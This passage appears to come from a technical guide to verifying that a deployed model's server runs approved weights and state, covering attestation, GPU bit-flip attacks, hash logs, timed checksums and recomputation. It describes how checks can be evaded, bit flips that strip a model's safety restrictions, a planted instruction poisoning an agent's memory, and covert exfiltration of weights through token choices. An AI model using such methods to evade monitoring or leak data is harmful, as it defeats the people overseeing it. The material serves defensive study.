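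A simpler approach is to keep a list of known machines. In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs the identifiers of its own CPUs. This works even against an attacker with a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate links each key to the chip it came from. A key extracted from the attacker's own server leads to an identifier that the organisation never signed. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate as soon as it sells the machine or suspects an intrusion, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

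Other schemes differ mainly in who compiles the list:

| Scheme | What the verifier checks in addition | Whom it newly has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A signing key that AMD issues for a registered cloud provider | The provider, and the AMD service that manages these keys |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner's signature on the machine's identifier | The owner |
| DCEA | A report from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified | The provider and the TPM |
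| Proof of Cloud Alliance | An entry in a shared register of chips and their locations | A majority of the member organisations, and their inspections |
| TEE Anchor | An organisation's certificate for the chip identifier | That organisation's guards and purchasing |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is the only one of these in which several independent organisations jointly endorse a machine. Its members may witness the machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and they vote on each new entry. Sakurai finds this costly compared with his own proposal, in which issuing a certificate takes a few milliseconds. The comparison is a little unfair, because that time covers only the signature and the organisation still has to pay for locks and guards.

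Whose endorsement the hospital needs depends on whom it suspects. If the AI company keeps the server in its own building and also signs the endorsement, the hospital learns only that the server belongs to the company. That exposes an outsider impersonating the company, but not a company technician who tampers with the server. To guard against the technician, the hospital needs an endorsement from someone who controls access to the server independently of the company, such as a cloud provider that hosts it.

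An endorsement also provides little evidence about what happened to the server before the organisation took custody. A previous owner or a dishonest supplier could have extracted the attestation key before delivering the server, and the chip identifier would still match. Sakurai therefore suggests resetting the stored platform data when the server enters service, which Intel's processors allow. He leaves the organisation to ensure that nobody altered the hardware in transit.

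## Changes made after the check

A server with a genuine chip in a guarded building can still run altered weights if someone changes them after the measurement. Suppose the hospital's server restarts on 1 May, hashes the weights, loads them into GPU memory and summarises letters until its next restart on 22 May. The hospital asks for a report every day and receives a fresh signature each time, but all 21 reports use the hash computed on 1 May. If an attacker alters the copy in GPU memory on 2 May, the next 20 reports will not show the change.

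The *time-of-check gap* is the interval between measuring data and using it. It begins for each block of data as soon as the hashing program has read that block. A sequential hash of the hospital's 128 GiB takes about seven minutes, so the first block has been unmonitored for about that long when the hash is ready. The program can prevent changes during the calculation by locking the memory before it starts, but protecting the memory for the three weeks that follow is harder.

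*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker could reprogram a city's electricity meters to report false readings, then restore the original software just before the daily check. Unannounced checks don't necessarily help, because the request arrives over the network and malicious software can detect it and erase itself.

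One proposed remedy is a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed. The device includes this record in its measurement, so the verifier learns how long the memory has been in its present state. The check is also faster, because the device usually doesn't have to hash all its memory.

This method of recording writes was built for microcontrollers with about 64 KB of memory. It would suit model weights too, since nothing should write to them after loading, but GPU makers would have to build it in. It would also miss any change that happens without a write.

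### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can drain charge from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers had known about this effect, called *Rowhammer*, in ordinary computer memory for about a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it in the memory of a separate graphics card. On an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off, they caused eight flips across four sections of memory. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent.

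Changing one bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and has a far larger effect than the ordinary weights around it.

Most flips are far less harmful. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which 100 random flips lowered an image model's accuracy by less than 1 per cent, while 13 carefully chosen ones reduced it to below 0.2 per cent. Language models are vulnerable to chosen flips too. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one published attack lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test from 70 to 37 per cent. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which 5 to 25 flips removed a model's safety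 restrictions. For the hospital, losing those restrictions is more worrying than nonsensical summaries, which staff would soon notice.

The attacker normally needs to know the weights to choose such bits. Anyone can download and study an open-weight model, whereas a supplier's private model gives some protection as long as nobody steals it. The attacker also has to cause the flips where he wants them, which is harder than changing bits in a simulation.

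### What error correction catches

Many GPUs can store extra check bits with their data, a feature called *error-correcting code* (ECC) memory. The workstation cards that researchers have attacked probably store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data.

| Change within 16 bytes | What the GPU does | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| One bit flips | Corrects it and adds one to an error count | None |
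| Two bits flip | Detects the error, can't correct it, and stops all programs | No answers until someone resets the GPU |
| Three or more bits flip | May "correct" the data to a wrong value | Possibly a wrong weight, with no alarm |
| A program writes a different weight | Computes new check bits to match | A wrong weight, with no alarm |

The last row is the reason why ECC can't replace a hash. It protects whatever data a program last wrote, including a backdoored model.

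After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to switch on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). ECC stopped the attacks known at the time because bit flips were so rare that two almost never fell within the same 16 bytes. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks. With ECC off, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips on four types of card.

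ECC had worked mainly because the earlier attacks were weak. The number of groups with two bit flips grows roughly with the square of the total number of flips. On the most vulnerable card, an A5000, about 94,000 flips fell among about 16.8 million groups of 16 bytes. If they had fallen at random, about 265 groups would have had two flips, and Lin and colleagues counted 306.

With ECC on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. An ordinary program could also gain full administrative rights. A detected error can still do harm, contrary to what had been assumed, because the GPU stops its programs only about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, and they can use the corrupted data in the meantime.

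NVIDIA has since changed its advice. It now recommends ECC together with strict limits on which parts of the host's memory a GPU can access, as well as monitoring error counts and unexpected resets, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. A sudden rise in corrected errors can be an early warning, so the hospital could ask its supplier to include the count in each report.

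The hospital's server is probably not affected by these attacks. The four cards are workstation models with a memory type called GDDR6, while large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers found no flips in HBM. HBM could still prove vulnerable, since GDDR6 with ECC also seemed safe for a year. The attacker must also be able to run a program on the same GPU, so the hospital can remove most of the risk by insisting on a GPU that serves nobody else and runs no untrusted code.

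### Hashing again while the model runs

A program can check for changes after loading by hashing the weights in GPU memory again at intervals. It needs reference values that match the layout of the data in GPU memory, which may differ from the layout in the file. The hospital's server could keep the leaf hashes of its Merkle tree as reference values.

If the speed-ups that Gan and Ghodsi measured on smaller models carried over, hashing all 128 GiB on the GPU would take perhaps two to eight seconds instead of seven minutes. At eight seconds, an hourly check would use 0.2 per cent of the GPU's time, and a check every minute about 13 per cent. The server could run the check at night or between requests, though an attacker could more easily predict a schedule that depends on the workload.

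Who runs the check matters more than its overhead. As with Sentry, an administrator who controls the checking program can make it report a false hash. The hospital should therefore want the program to run inside the confidential virtual machine, where the administrator can't change it and the launch measurement can cover it.

This still doesn't isolate the check from the driver, which runs in the same virtual machine. The driver controls which memory the GPU reads and passes the results back. A compromised driver could direct the hashing program to a clean copy, or return the stored leaf hashes without reading anything. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU, so compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's integrity. The driver has its own time-of-check gap, because the launch measurement would reveal a driver replaced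 before start-up but not one that an attacker took over a week later.

A security processor inside the GPU would be a better place for the check, because the driver can't alter that processor's firmware. Only NVIDIA could add the check there, since the GPU accepts only firmware that the company has signed. Until NVIDIA does so, restarting the server regularly is a crude but useful substitute. A restart removes any change that exists only in memory, including a compromised driver, and makes the server measure and load everything again. With a restart every night, such a change would last at most a day, but the hospital would never learn that it had happened, and the attacker could get back in the same way.

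### How the interval limits the damage

*ERASMUS* (2017) describes a design in which a device measures itself at one interval, T_M, and a verifier collects the measurements at another, T_C. T_M determines how long a change can exist without being recorded, and T_C determines how long a recorded change can go unnoticed by the verifier. If the hospital's server hashes its weights every hour and the hospital collects the results once a day, the server records a lasting change within an hour, but the hospital may not find out until the next day.

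An attacker can escape detection by undoing a change before the next check. Suppose he needs altered weights for ten minutes. If he knows the schedule, he can act just after a check and never be caught. If checks come once an hour at a moment he can't predict, he has a one-in-six chance of being caught each time. After 13 attempts, the chance that he has been caught at least once is about 91 per cent. *ERASMUS* also suggests irregular intervals.

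Choosing the interval by how long an attack takes today is risky. Tahmasivand and colleagues argued in 2025 that longer intervals could be safe, because researchers had needed about 30 hours per section of GPU memory to cause one effective flip. According to The Next Web, GPUThor shortened a complete attack from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes the following year. The hospital would do better to base the interval on how many unreliable summaries it could tolerate. For letters that can wait an hour, it could also hold back each hour's summaries until the next check succeeds, so that no summary affected by a lasting change reaches a doctor.

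### Checking a sample

Instead of hashing everything, the program can hash k randomly chosen blocks out of n. If m blocks have changed, the probability of finding at least one of them is

P = 1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n, and C(n−m, k) is the number of ways to choose only unaltered ones. For the hospital's 131,072 blocks, this gives:

| Altered blocks | Chance of detection with 300 blocks | Chance of detection with 3,000 blocks |
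|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 100 | 20% | 90% |
| 1,311 (1 per cent) | 95% | Practically 100% |

A flipped bit alters only one block. To find that block with 95 per cent probability in a single check, the program would have to hash 95 per cent of the weights.

Repeated random sampling eventually finds a lasting change, but at 300 blocks a minute it takes about 22 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered block. Shuffling all the blocks into a secret order and checking them 300 at a time is more efficient. This covers every block in 437 minutes, a little over seven hours, by which time independent samples would have only a 63 per cent chance of having found the altered block. The program should reshuffle after each round so that an attacker can't learn the order. A block might then come first in one round and last in the next, so the longest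 gap between checks of the same block is almost two rounds, or about 14½ hours.

### Short signatures for weights

Earlier researchers tried to reduce the computation the check needs so that it could run every time the model answers. Their "signatures" are short check values rather than digital signatures, and anyone who knows the secrets behind them can bypass them.

Li and colleagues designed RADAR for weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers. It puts weights from different places in a layer into groups and adds up each group, with a secret key deciding which weights count as negative. It then keeps two bits of the sum M:

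S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

For a group with the weights 5, −3, 12 and 7, where the key reverses the sign of the second, the sum is 5 + 3 + 12 + 7 = 27 and both signature bits are 0. If an attacker flips the highest bit of the first weight, 5 becomes −123, the sum falls to −101, and both signature bits change to 1. Flipping the lowest bit instead turns 5 into 4, so the sum is 26 and the signature stays the same. RADAR's design tolerates such misses because the attack it was built to detect almost always flips the highest bit.

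In tests on ResNet-18, a small image model, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips and added less than 1 per cent to the running time. It also sets every weight in a suspicious group to zero. With groups of 512 weights, this raised the attacked model's accuracy from 0.18 per cent to 61 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent before the attack.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, compute an 8-bit hash for each of the layers most vulnerable to attack. The program reads the layer's bytes xᵢ in a secret order and updates

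hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ),

where T is a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Because no two entries in T are equal, a change to a single byte always changes the final hash. If several bytes change, the hash comes out the same with a probability of 1 in 256. They report that HASHTAG detected every attack they tried, raised no false alarms and took less than 1 per cent of the running time. But they tested it against an attack that goes for the most vulnerable layers, which are the ones it checks. It would miss any change to the other layers.

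A large language model has far more weights to check, so LM-Fix runs a fixed test text through the model after each request. It compares the numbers in the last layer with stored ones before the user receives the answer. It detected more than 94 per cent of single bit flips and nearly all multiple ones. With a test text of 200 tokens, the check added about 1 to 7.7 per cent to the running time. It can also reveal errors in the GPU's cache or arithmetic, which a hash of the weights would miss. However, the numbers match exactly only if the GPU always rounds in the same way. An attacker who knows the test text could also look for a change that affects other texts but not this one, such as a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase.

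SANAI also repairs the damage. It needs no extra memory because it hides error-correcting data in the lowest bits of less sensitive weights, in places that depend on a secret key. In tests on language models with up to 13 billion parameters, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12 per cent of the bits were wrong. However, Rahaman and colleagues assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in those that hold the correcting data. Hiding the data also changes the weights slightly, so the hospital would need a new reference value.

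These methods are useful against accidental faults and attackers who can flip only a few bits. The hospital still needs a cryptographic hash, and a protected program to compute it, to guard against an administrator who can read the secrets or replace the whole model.

### State that is meant to change

Some data that shape a model's answers must change while the system runs, so a fixed reference value would soon be out of date. Suppose the hospital expands its summarization system into an *agent*, a model that carries out multi-step tasks and can use other programs. The agent looks up guidelines in a *retrieval store*, a searchable collection of documents, and saves notes for later sessions in a memory.

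| State | Who changes it | How often | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The supplier | Every few months | Compare its hash with an approved list before loading |
| System prompt | The supplier or the hospital | Occasionally | The same, after someone has read the new text |
| Retrieval store | Hospital staff | Daily | Log each added, altered or deleted document |
| Agent's memory | The model | In every session | Log each note and the session that produced it |
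| Cache | The inference program | With every word | Delete it regularly and recompute it |

The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that the model doesn't have to process it again. The cache changes too fast to log, but the program can always rebuild it from the weights and the text. It can also hide a change to the system prompt. If a server keeps the intermediate results for its system prompt, an attacker could alter the prompt file, wait for the server to process it and then restore the original. The file's hash would be correct, but the model would keep following the altered prompt unless the server checked that the cache matched the file.

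### A log that chains its entries

For the prompt, the store and the agent's memory, the server can keep a *hash-chained log*. Each change adds an entry e, and the server computes

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

starting from a fixed value L₀. This is the same operation by which a TPM extends a register. Each entry records the time, who made the change, and the hash s of the complete state before and after it:

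| Entry | Who | What happened | State hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | A pharmacist | Added a dosage guideline to the store | s₀ → s₁ |
| e₂ | The agent | Wrote a note into its memory | s₁ → s₂ |
| e₃ | An administrator | Changed a sentence in the system prompt | s₂ → s₃ |

The hospital knows s₀ and L₀ from the day it approved the system. In the evening, it receives the log and a signed report with L₃ and a fresh measurement of the current state. It then checks three things:

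1. It recomputes the chain from L₀ and compares the result with L₃. If someone has edited, removed or reordered an entry, the values differ.
2. It checks that each entry starts from the state in which the previous one ended.
3. It compares s₃ with the measured state. A difference means that someone has changed the state without logging it, or has restored an older version.

An attacker who controls the logging program could rewrite an entry and recompute every later value. To prevent this, the hospital has to keep the latest L where he can't reach it. If it collects L every hour, he can rewrite at most the last hour of entries. Someone who changes the state and restores it between two measurements leaves no trace in the log, so the time-of-check gap remains here too.

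The log shows what changed, but not whether the change was proper. Suppose a patient's letter contains a planted instruction to remember that a certain drug is safe with alcohol. If the agent saves this to its memory, the approved program has made the change in the normal way, and every hash is correct. The same is true if the pharmacist types 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The hospital can require a second person's signature for new guidelines, or forbid the agent to save medical claims. These rules control who may change what, but someone still has to judge whether the content is right.

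The log is more useful after a mistake, because the hospital can find the entry that introduced the false note, restore the state before it, and list the letters that the agent has processed since. It can do this only if it has kept the contents of the changes as well as their hashes. Those contents may include patients' data that the hospital later has to delete, so it should store them separately and put only their hashes in the chain. Each hash should be computed with a long random value so that nobody can use it to guess the contents. After a deletion, the chain can still be verified, but the entry shows only that something changed.

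## Checks that do not rely on the machine's security chip

The hospital can believe the server's reports only if it trusts the key that signs them, and researchers have extracted such keys from Intel processors. A verifier that doesn't trust the key can time the server on a calculation that cheating would slow down, or repeat some of the server's work elsewhere and compare the results.

### A checksum against the clock

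A *timed checksum* needs no secret inside the machine, but the verifier has to know the exact hardware and what its memory should contain. The verifier sends a nonce. The server turns it into a starting value C₀ and then walks through its memory of N words:

aᵢ = Cᵢ mod N

Cᵢ₊₁ = f(Cᵢ, M[aᵢ])

M[aᵢ] is the word at address aᵢ, and f is a short series of additions and bit operations. Each value of C determines which word the server reads next, so nobody can work out the order of the reads before the nonce arrives. The verifier repeats the reads on its own copy of the memory and accepts the server's final value only if it matches its own and arrives on time.

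An attacker who has changed a few words of memory can keep the originals elsewhere and substitute them whenever the walk reaches a changed address. But he can't predict when that will happen, so his program has to check every address. If a step normally takes 20 instructions and the check adds one more, his program runs about 5 per cent slower, which is easy to notice after a few million steps.

SWATT, a 2004 design for small embedded devices, walks through the whole memory in this way. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) reports that SWATT takes too long to be practical on machines with large memories. The hospital's weights fill 2³⁵ four-byte words, and a random walk needs about 24 steps per word to reach nearly all of them. At 100 nanoseconds a step, the walk would take 23 hours.

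Pioneer, published a year later for Intel's Pentium 4 processor, computes a checksum over only a small verification program, which includes the checksum code itself. Once the verifier knows that this program is intact and running, the program can hash everything else in the ordinary way.

### SAGE on a data-centre GPU

Ivanov and colleagues applied Pioneer's approach to NVIDIA's A100 and revised their preprint for a conference paper, *SAGE* (2023). The verifier is a program in an SGX enclave, a trusted execution environment in Intel processors, on the same machine as the GPU. A check goes like this:

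1. The enclave loads the checksum program into a 512 KiB region of GPU memory and fills the rest of the region with pseudo-random values.
2. It starts a timer and sends a separate random challenge to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors.
3. The multiprocessors walk through the region. The program keeps nearly all their arithmetic units and registers busy, so an attacker's extra code has to wait its turn or store its data in slower memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of four.
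4. The GPU adds up the results and returns one value. The enclave checks the value and the time.
5. The enclave and the GPU agree on a key, using the checksum as a short-lived secret. From then on, the program on the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with this key.

The hospital's weights are far too large for the 512 KiB region, but the enclave could send them to the GPU over the protected connection, or have the verified program hash them there.

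An attacker could cheat by running an altered checksum program that reads from a clean copy of the original. SAGE counters this with *self-modifying code*. In every round, the program overwrites part of one of its own instructions with the current checksum and later reads that instruction as data. An attacker with two copies has to update both, which takes time.

| Version of the checksum | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time for the verifier to compute the right answer |
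|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4941 s | 99% | 22 to 102 s |
| Plain, with one useless instruction added | 0.4977 s | 98% | 22 to 102 s |
| Self-modifying | 0.1309 s | 75% | 10 to 47 s |
| Self-modifying, with an extra inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 8 to 39 minutes |

The times in the last column depend on the processor. They are long because an ordinary processor has to emulate a GPU, but the verifier chooses the challenges and can compute the answers in advance.

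Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, two and a half standard deviations above the plain version's average. An honest GPU exceeds this limit about once in 200 attempts and then repeats the check. With one instruction added, even the shortest time was 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the verifier would have detected the change.

This result is impressive, but it comes from the version without self-modifying code, and that version doesn't resist the two-copy attack. The self-modifying version leaves the GPU idle about a quarter of the time, because the hardware can't fetch the changed instructions fast enough. Its loop also has 8,342 instructions instead of 428, so adding one instruction lengthens the loop by about 0.01 per cent instead of 0.2. Ivanov and colleagues think GPU makers could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the instruction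 cache. For now, no version of SAGE has both protections at a practical speed.

The random walk may also miss some words. The paper calculates that any particular word has a 0.85 per cent chance of going unread after 2.5 million random reads, which it calls negligible. A second run with a new challenge would reduce this to about 0.007 per cent.

The two papers assume different attackers. In the preprint, the attacker may have physical access to the server but can't attack the GPU chip itself, and the verifier trusts the GPU's driver. The conference paper considers only remote attackers, who may change any software on the host but not the firmware or the hardware.

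The hospital's main difficulty is the local verifier. The hospital can't time the GPU from its own building, so it has to trust the enclave's measurements, and it relies on an attestation by the Intel processor to know that the enclave is genuine. SAGE therefore still needs a key in the CPU, though not in the GPU. Ivanov and colleagues recommend using software and hardware attestation together, since the guarantees hold as long as either method is secure. That is true for someone beside the machine, but a forged CPU report could lead a distant hospital to trust an enclave that never timed the GPU.

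### Faster chips, outside help and network delay

A timed checksum fails if the server can calculate faster than the verifier expects. The extra instruction in SAGE's test added only 0.7 per cent to the running time, so a clock running 1 per cent faster would hide the delay. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's model and clock speed and that software can't alter the hardware configuration.

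An attacker could also gain time by writing a faster program for the same calculation. The preprint argues that nobody can optimise the calculation further because it already runs at the GPU's peak speed. That doesn't quite follow, because a program with unnecessary steps can also keep a GPU fully occupied. In 2019, Gligor and Woo proposed a checksum for ordinary processors, with a proof that no other program can compute it in less time or memory than theirs. The proof applies to an idealised computer on which every instruction takes the same time, and the checksum can take minutes to compute.

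Another processor might calculate the answer for the GPU being checked. If the helper is a GPU in the same server, Ivanov and colleagues suggest checking the fastest GPU first and keeping it under control while checking the others. If the helper is elsewhere, they rely on the network delay to make its answer late. But a round trip between servers in a data centre takes only 1 to 2 microseconds over a fast connection, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SAGE's time limit allows about 2.3 milliseconds more than the average, which is more than a thousand times as long as the round trip. An identical, clean GPU in the next rack could therefore answer in time.

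Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the checksum until the tolerance is smaller than the network delay. The shortest version they measured took 131 milliseconds. A version with a tolerance of 1 microsecond would probably have to be far shorter, and even then the timing might not be regular enough.

A remote verifier has to allow for variation in network delay. If the delay between the hospital and the server varies by 50 milliseconds, the plain checksum would have to run for about seven seconds for one extra instruction to add more than that. But a tolerance of 50 milliseconds would also give the server time to get help from a computer in another city.

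### Filling the memory and adding a PUF

A cheating server needs space for its second copy. The verifier can remove that space by filling all unused memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it on a short deadline. On a B200 GPU, the hospital's weights leave about 46 GB free. If an attacker deletes 1 GB of the random data to make room for an adapter, 200 requests would detect the deletion about 99 per cent of the time.

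The data must be truly random. If a short formula produced them, the server could delete them and recalculate whatever the verifier asked for. The server must also be unable to fetch them from elsewhere in time. Ordinary memory responds in roughly 100 nanoseconds and the fastest solid-state disks in a few microseconds, so a verifier can distinguish them by timing responses from nearby. Distinguishing one server's memory from another's is harder, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a network.

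Filling the memory interrupts normal work because the model needs free space for its cache. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a *pod*, a group of up to a few hundred AI chips, takes tens of minutes, and filling its disks takes hours. That would be acceptable after maintenance or before a new model goes into service, but not every hour. The check also cannot detect changes made after the memory is free again.

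PUFatt, a design for embedded devices, makes outside help harder by including a PUF in the checksum. In simplified form, each step becomes

Cᵢ₊₁ = f(Cᵢ, M[aᵢ], PUF(Cᵢ)).

A faster helper can no longer finish the calculation alone, because every step needs a response from the original chip. If the walk has 100,000 steps and each exchange takes 2 microseconds, the exchanges add 0.2 seconds, far more than SAGE's tolerance.

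To check the responses, the verifier also needs either a long list of correct ones or a mathematical model of the PUF, and anyone who steals that model can give it to a helper. An attacker might also learn the PUF's behaviour from recorded responses, as happened with arbiter PUFs. Today's GPUs have no suitable PUF. Ivanov and colleagues rejected the known ones as a source of random numbers because they require a reset or depend on settings that the attacker controls, such as the voltage.

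### Running some requests again

*Recomputation* checks the server's answers instead of its memory. Suppose the hospital and the supplier agree on an auditor with its own computer and a copy of the approved weights W. Each evening, the hospital picks 50 of the day's letters at random and sends them to the auditor with the summaries it received. The auditor runs the letters through W and compares the results with those summaries. The server can't treat the chosen letters differently, because the hospital chooses them after the summaries are written.

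This check can reveal altered weights, a changed system prompt, a compromised driver or a flipped bit, if the problem affected one of the sampled summaries. It needs no key in the server and no measurement that could be out of date. It can't reveal whether the server secretly copied the letters. It also often misses rare tampering. If an attacker falsifies one summary out of 10,000, a sample of 50 has only a 1 in 200 chance of including it.

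The auditor can't simply hash both summaries, because an honest server and an honest auditor often get slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. The common number format bf16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers, and 257 rounds to 256. This gives

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

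The effect is worse when large numbers cancel:

(256 + 1) − 256 = 0, but (256 − 256) + 1 = 1.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) found that most errors in bf16 language model calculations come from zeros of this kind. The order of additions can depend on the type of GPU, the software version, how many GPUs share a layer and how the GPU schedules its work. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. From that word on, the texts from two runs may differ completely.

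### Repeating the calculation exactly

An auditor could avoid these differences by repeating every addition in its original order. According to Cankaya, the auditor would have to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the server divided the model among its GPUs, the software versions, and how many requests the server processed together in each step (the *batch size*). Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the server has to log just one whole number per step. The server must also avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of the GPU finishes first.

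The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces a GPU's rounding in software and demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Another system, Verde, fixes the order of the additions in advance and uses a more precise number format, so that several types of NVIDIA GPU give identical results.

With exact repetition, a single different bit is a mismatch, so an attacker can't hide changes within a tolerance. But an honest server will also fail if its log has one wrong entry. Cankaya hasn't optimised his proof-of-concept emulator for speed, so it is unclear how many letters an auditor could practically check with it.

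### Fingerprints with a tolerance

TOPLOC accepts small differences. It uses *activations* from the model's last layer, which are intermediate numbers calculated on the way to each word. Ong and colleagues found that rounding errors mostly affect small activations. When they generated texts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then recalculated the activations, the 128 largest had the same exponent in 99.5 per cent of cases, compared with 91.5 per cent for all 4,096.

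The server makes a fingerprint after every 32 tokens:

1. It finds the 128 largest activations and notes their positions and values.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic with remainders so that the polynomial itself involves no rounding.
3. It stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients, each two bytes long, and the number used for the remainders.

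This comes to 258 bytes, compared with 768 bytes for storing the positions and values directly and 262 KB for storing all the activations. A summary of 512 tokens needs about 4 KB.

The auditor runs the finished text through W, finds the 128 largest activations itself and inserts their positions into the polynomial to get the server's values. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it also compares the *mantissas*, the digits of the numbers, which range from 0 to 127. It rejects the fingerprint if the average difference between mantissas is above 10 or the median is above 8.

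Checking a text is much faster than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on computers whose owners don't have to trust one another, reports that TOPLOC checks a text up to 100 times faster than the original computer wrote it. The project rewards valid batches of work and penalises invalid ones, and it can save more time by checking only a random sample.

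In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or number format. They had no false alarms on honest runs, which included different GPUs, different ways of dividing the model and different software for the same calculation. These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because the researchers chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in such runs. With 400 prompts per set-up, they could also easily have missed a false-alarm rate of half a per cent.

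A more serious limitation is that matching activations show only that someone ran W over the finished text, not that W wrote it. TOPLOC still works well against a provider that switches to a cheaper model to save money, because having to run W as well reduces the savings. But someone who wants to falsify the hospital's summaries wouldn't mind the extra cost. INTELLECT-2 therefore has a separate check of how the computer chose its tokens.

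An auditor can check a server's output without relying on its security chip if the server has to take its random numbers from a seed fixed in advance. An auditor who reruns the declared model with the same prompt and seed should get the same token at almost every position, except where two tokens were nearly tied. A few mismatches are normal, but many indicate a different model or prompt. *DiFR*, a method from late 2025, also tests whether a text came from the declared model despite rounding differences. Cankaya describes it as an efficient check that can detect quantisation and any other change with at least as large a numerical effect.

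| Method | What the auditor compares | How it deals with honest differences | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Every bit | Repeats the original order of additions | Nothing in the letters it checks |
| TOPLOC | The largest activations | Allows differences up to fixed thresholds | A text by another model, or a change with a very small effect |
| DiFR | Whether the text fits the declared model | Applies a statistical test | A change with a smaller effect than quantisation |

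A dishonest server could also use the tolerance to send out data secretly, such as stolen weights. Wherever two tokens are nearly tied, it could choose between them to encode a 0 or a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) analyses how much information such choices can carry. According to Cankaya, the paper's upper limit is orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier work.

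### MIRI's design for rival states

Recomputation needs a complete record of what the server did. The hospital has one for its own letters, because it sent them and received the summaries. A government that wants to check a rival's data centres has no such record, because it isn't a customer. Cankaya's design is meant for this case, where two states distrust each other's chips and have the best hackers in the world. It doesn't rely on PUFs, seals or signing keys as its only defence.

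1. Devices called *network taps* copy all traffic that enters or leaves a pod of AI servers. They hash the traffic in small portions and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover recalculates the hashes to make sure that the taps aren't leaking anything else. It keeps the traffic itself, along with the data needed to repeat the calculations.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The prover has to bring the matching traffic into an isolated room in its own data centre.
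4. The room contains at least three separate computer systems. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the hashes, repeats the calculations and examines whether the work was allowed.
5. A result leaves the room only if all the systems agree on it.

The systems need fast AI chips to repeat the calculations, and nobody can prove that such chips are free of hidden flaws. Each system therefore has a second, much simpler computer that controls the AI chip. This computer gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, and compares the chip's result with that answer itself, so a manipulated chip can't forge a match.

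The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The design removes the need to trust a chip maker, but guards and cameras still have to make sure that nobody rewires the taps or carries data past them.

Cankaya presents it as a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Many of the parts already exist, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and telephone companies use. Some still have to be developed, including a tap-side filter, built entirely from fixed circuits, that removes hidden messages from the traffic. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a bit that flipped by chance, and how to determine which is another open problem. If the two states can't agree on a procedure for finding the cause, a cheating state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction,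 and an honest state may face false accusations.

As an alternative to the isolated room, Cankaya considers *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a prover show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Ong and colleagues estimate 23 days for a 2,000-token answer because they assume a separate proof for each token. If one pass over the finished text is enough, as it is for TOPLOC, a single GPU could prove about a hundred letters a day, which is enough to check a sample. However, the proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, so its results don't exactly match those of the real server.

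### Testing a model through questions alone

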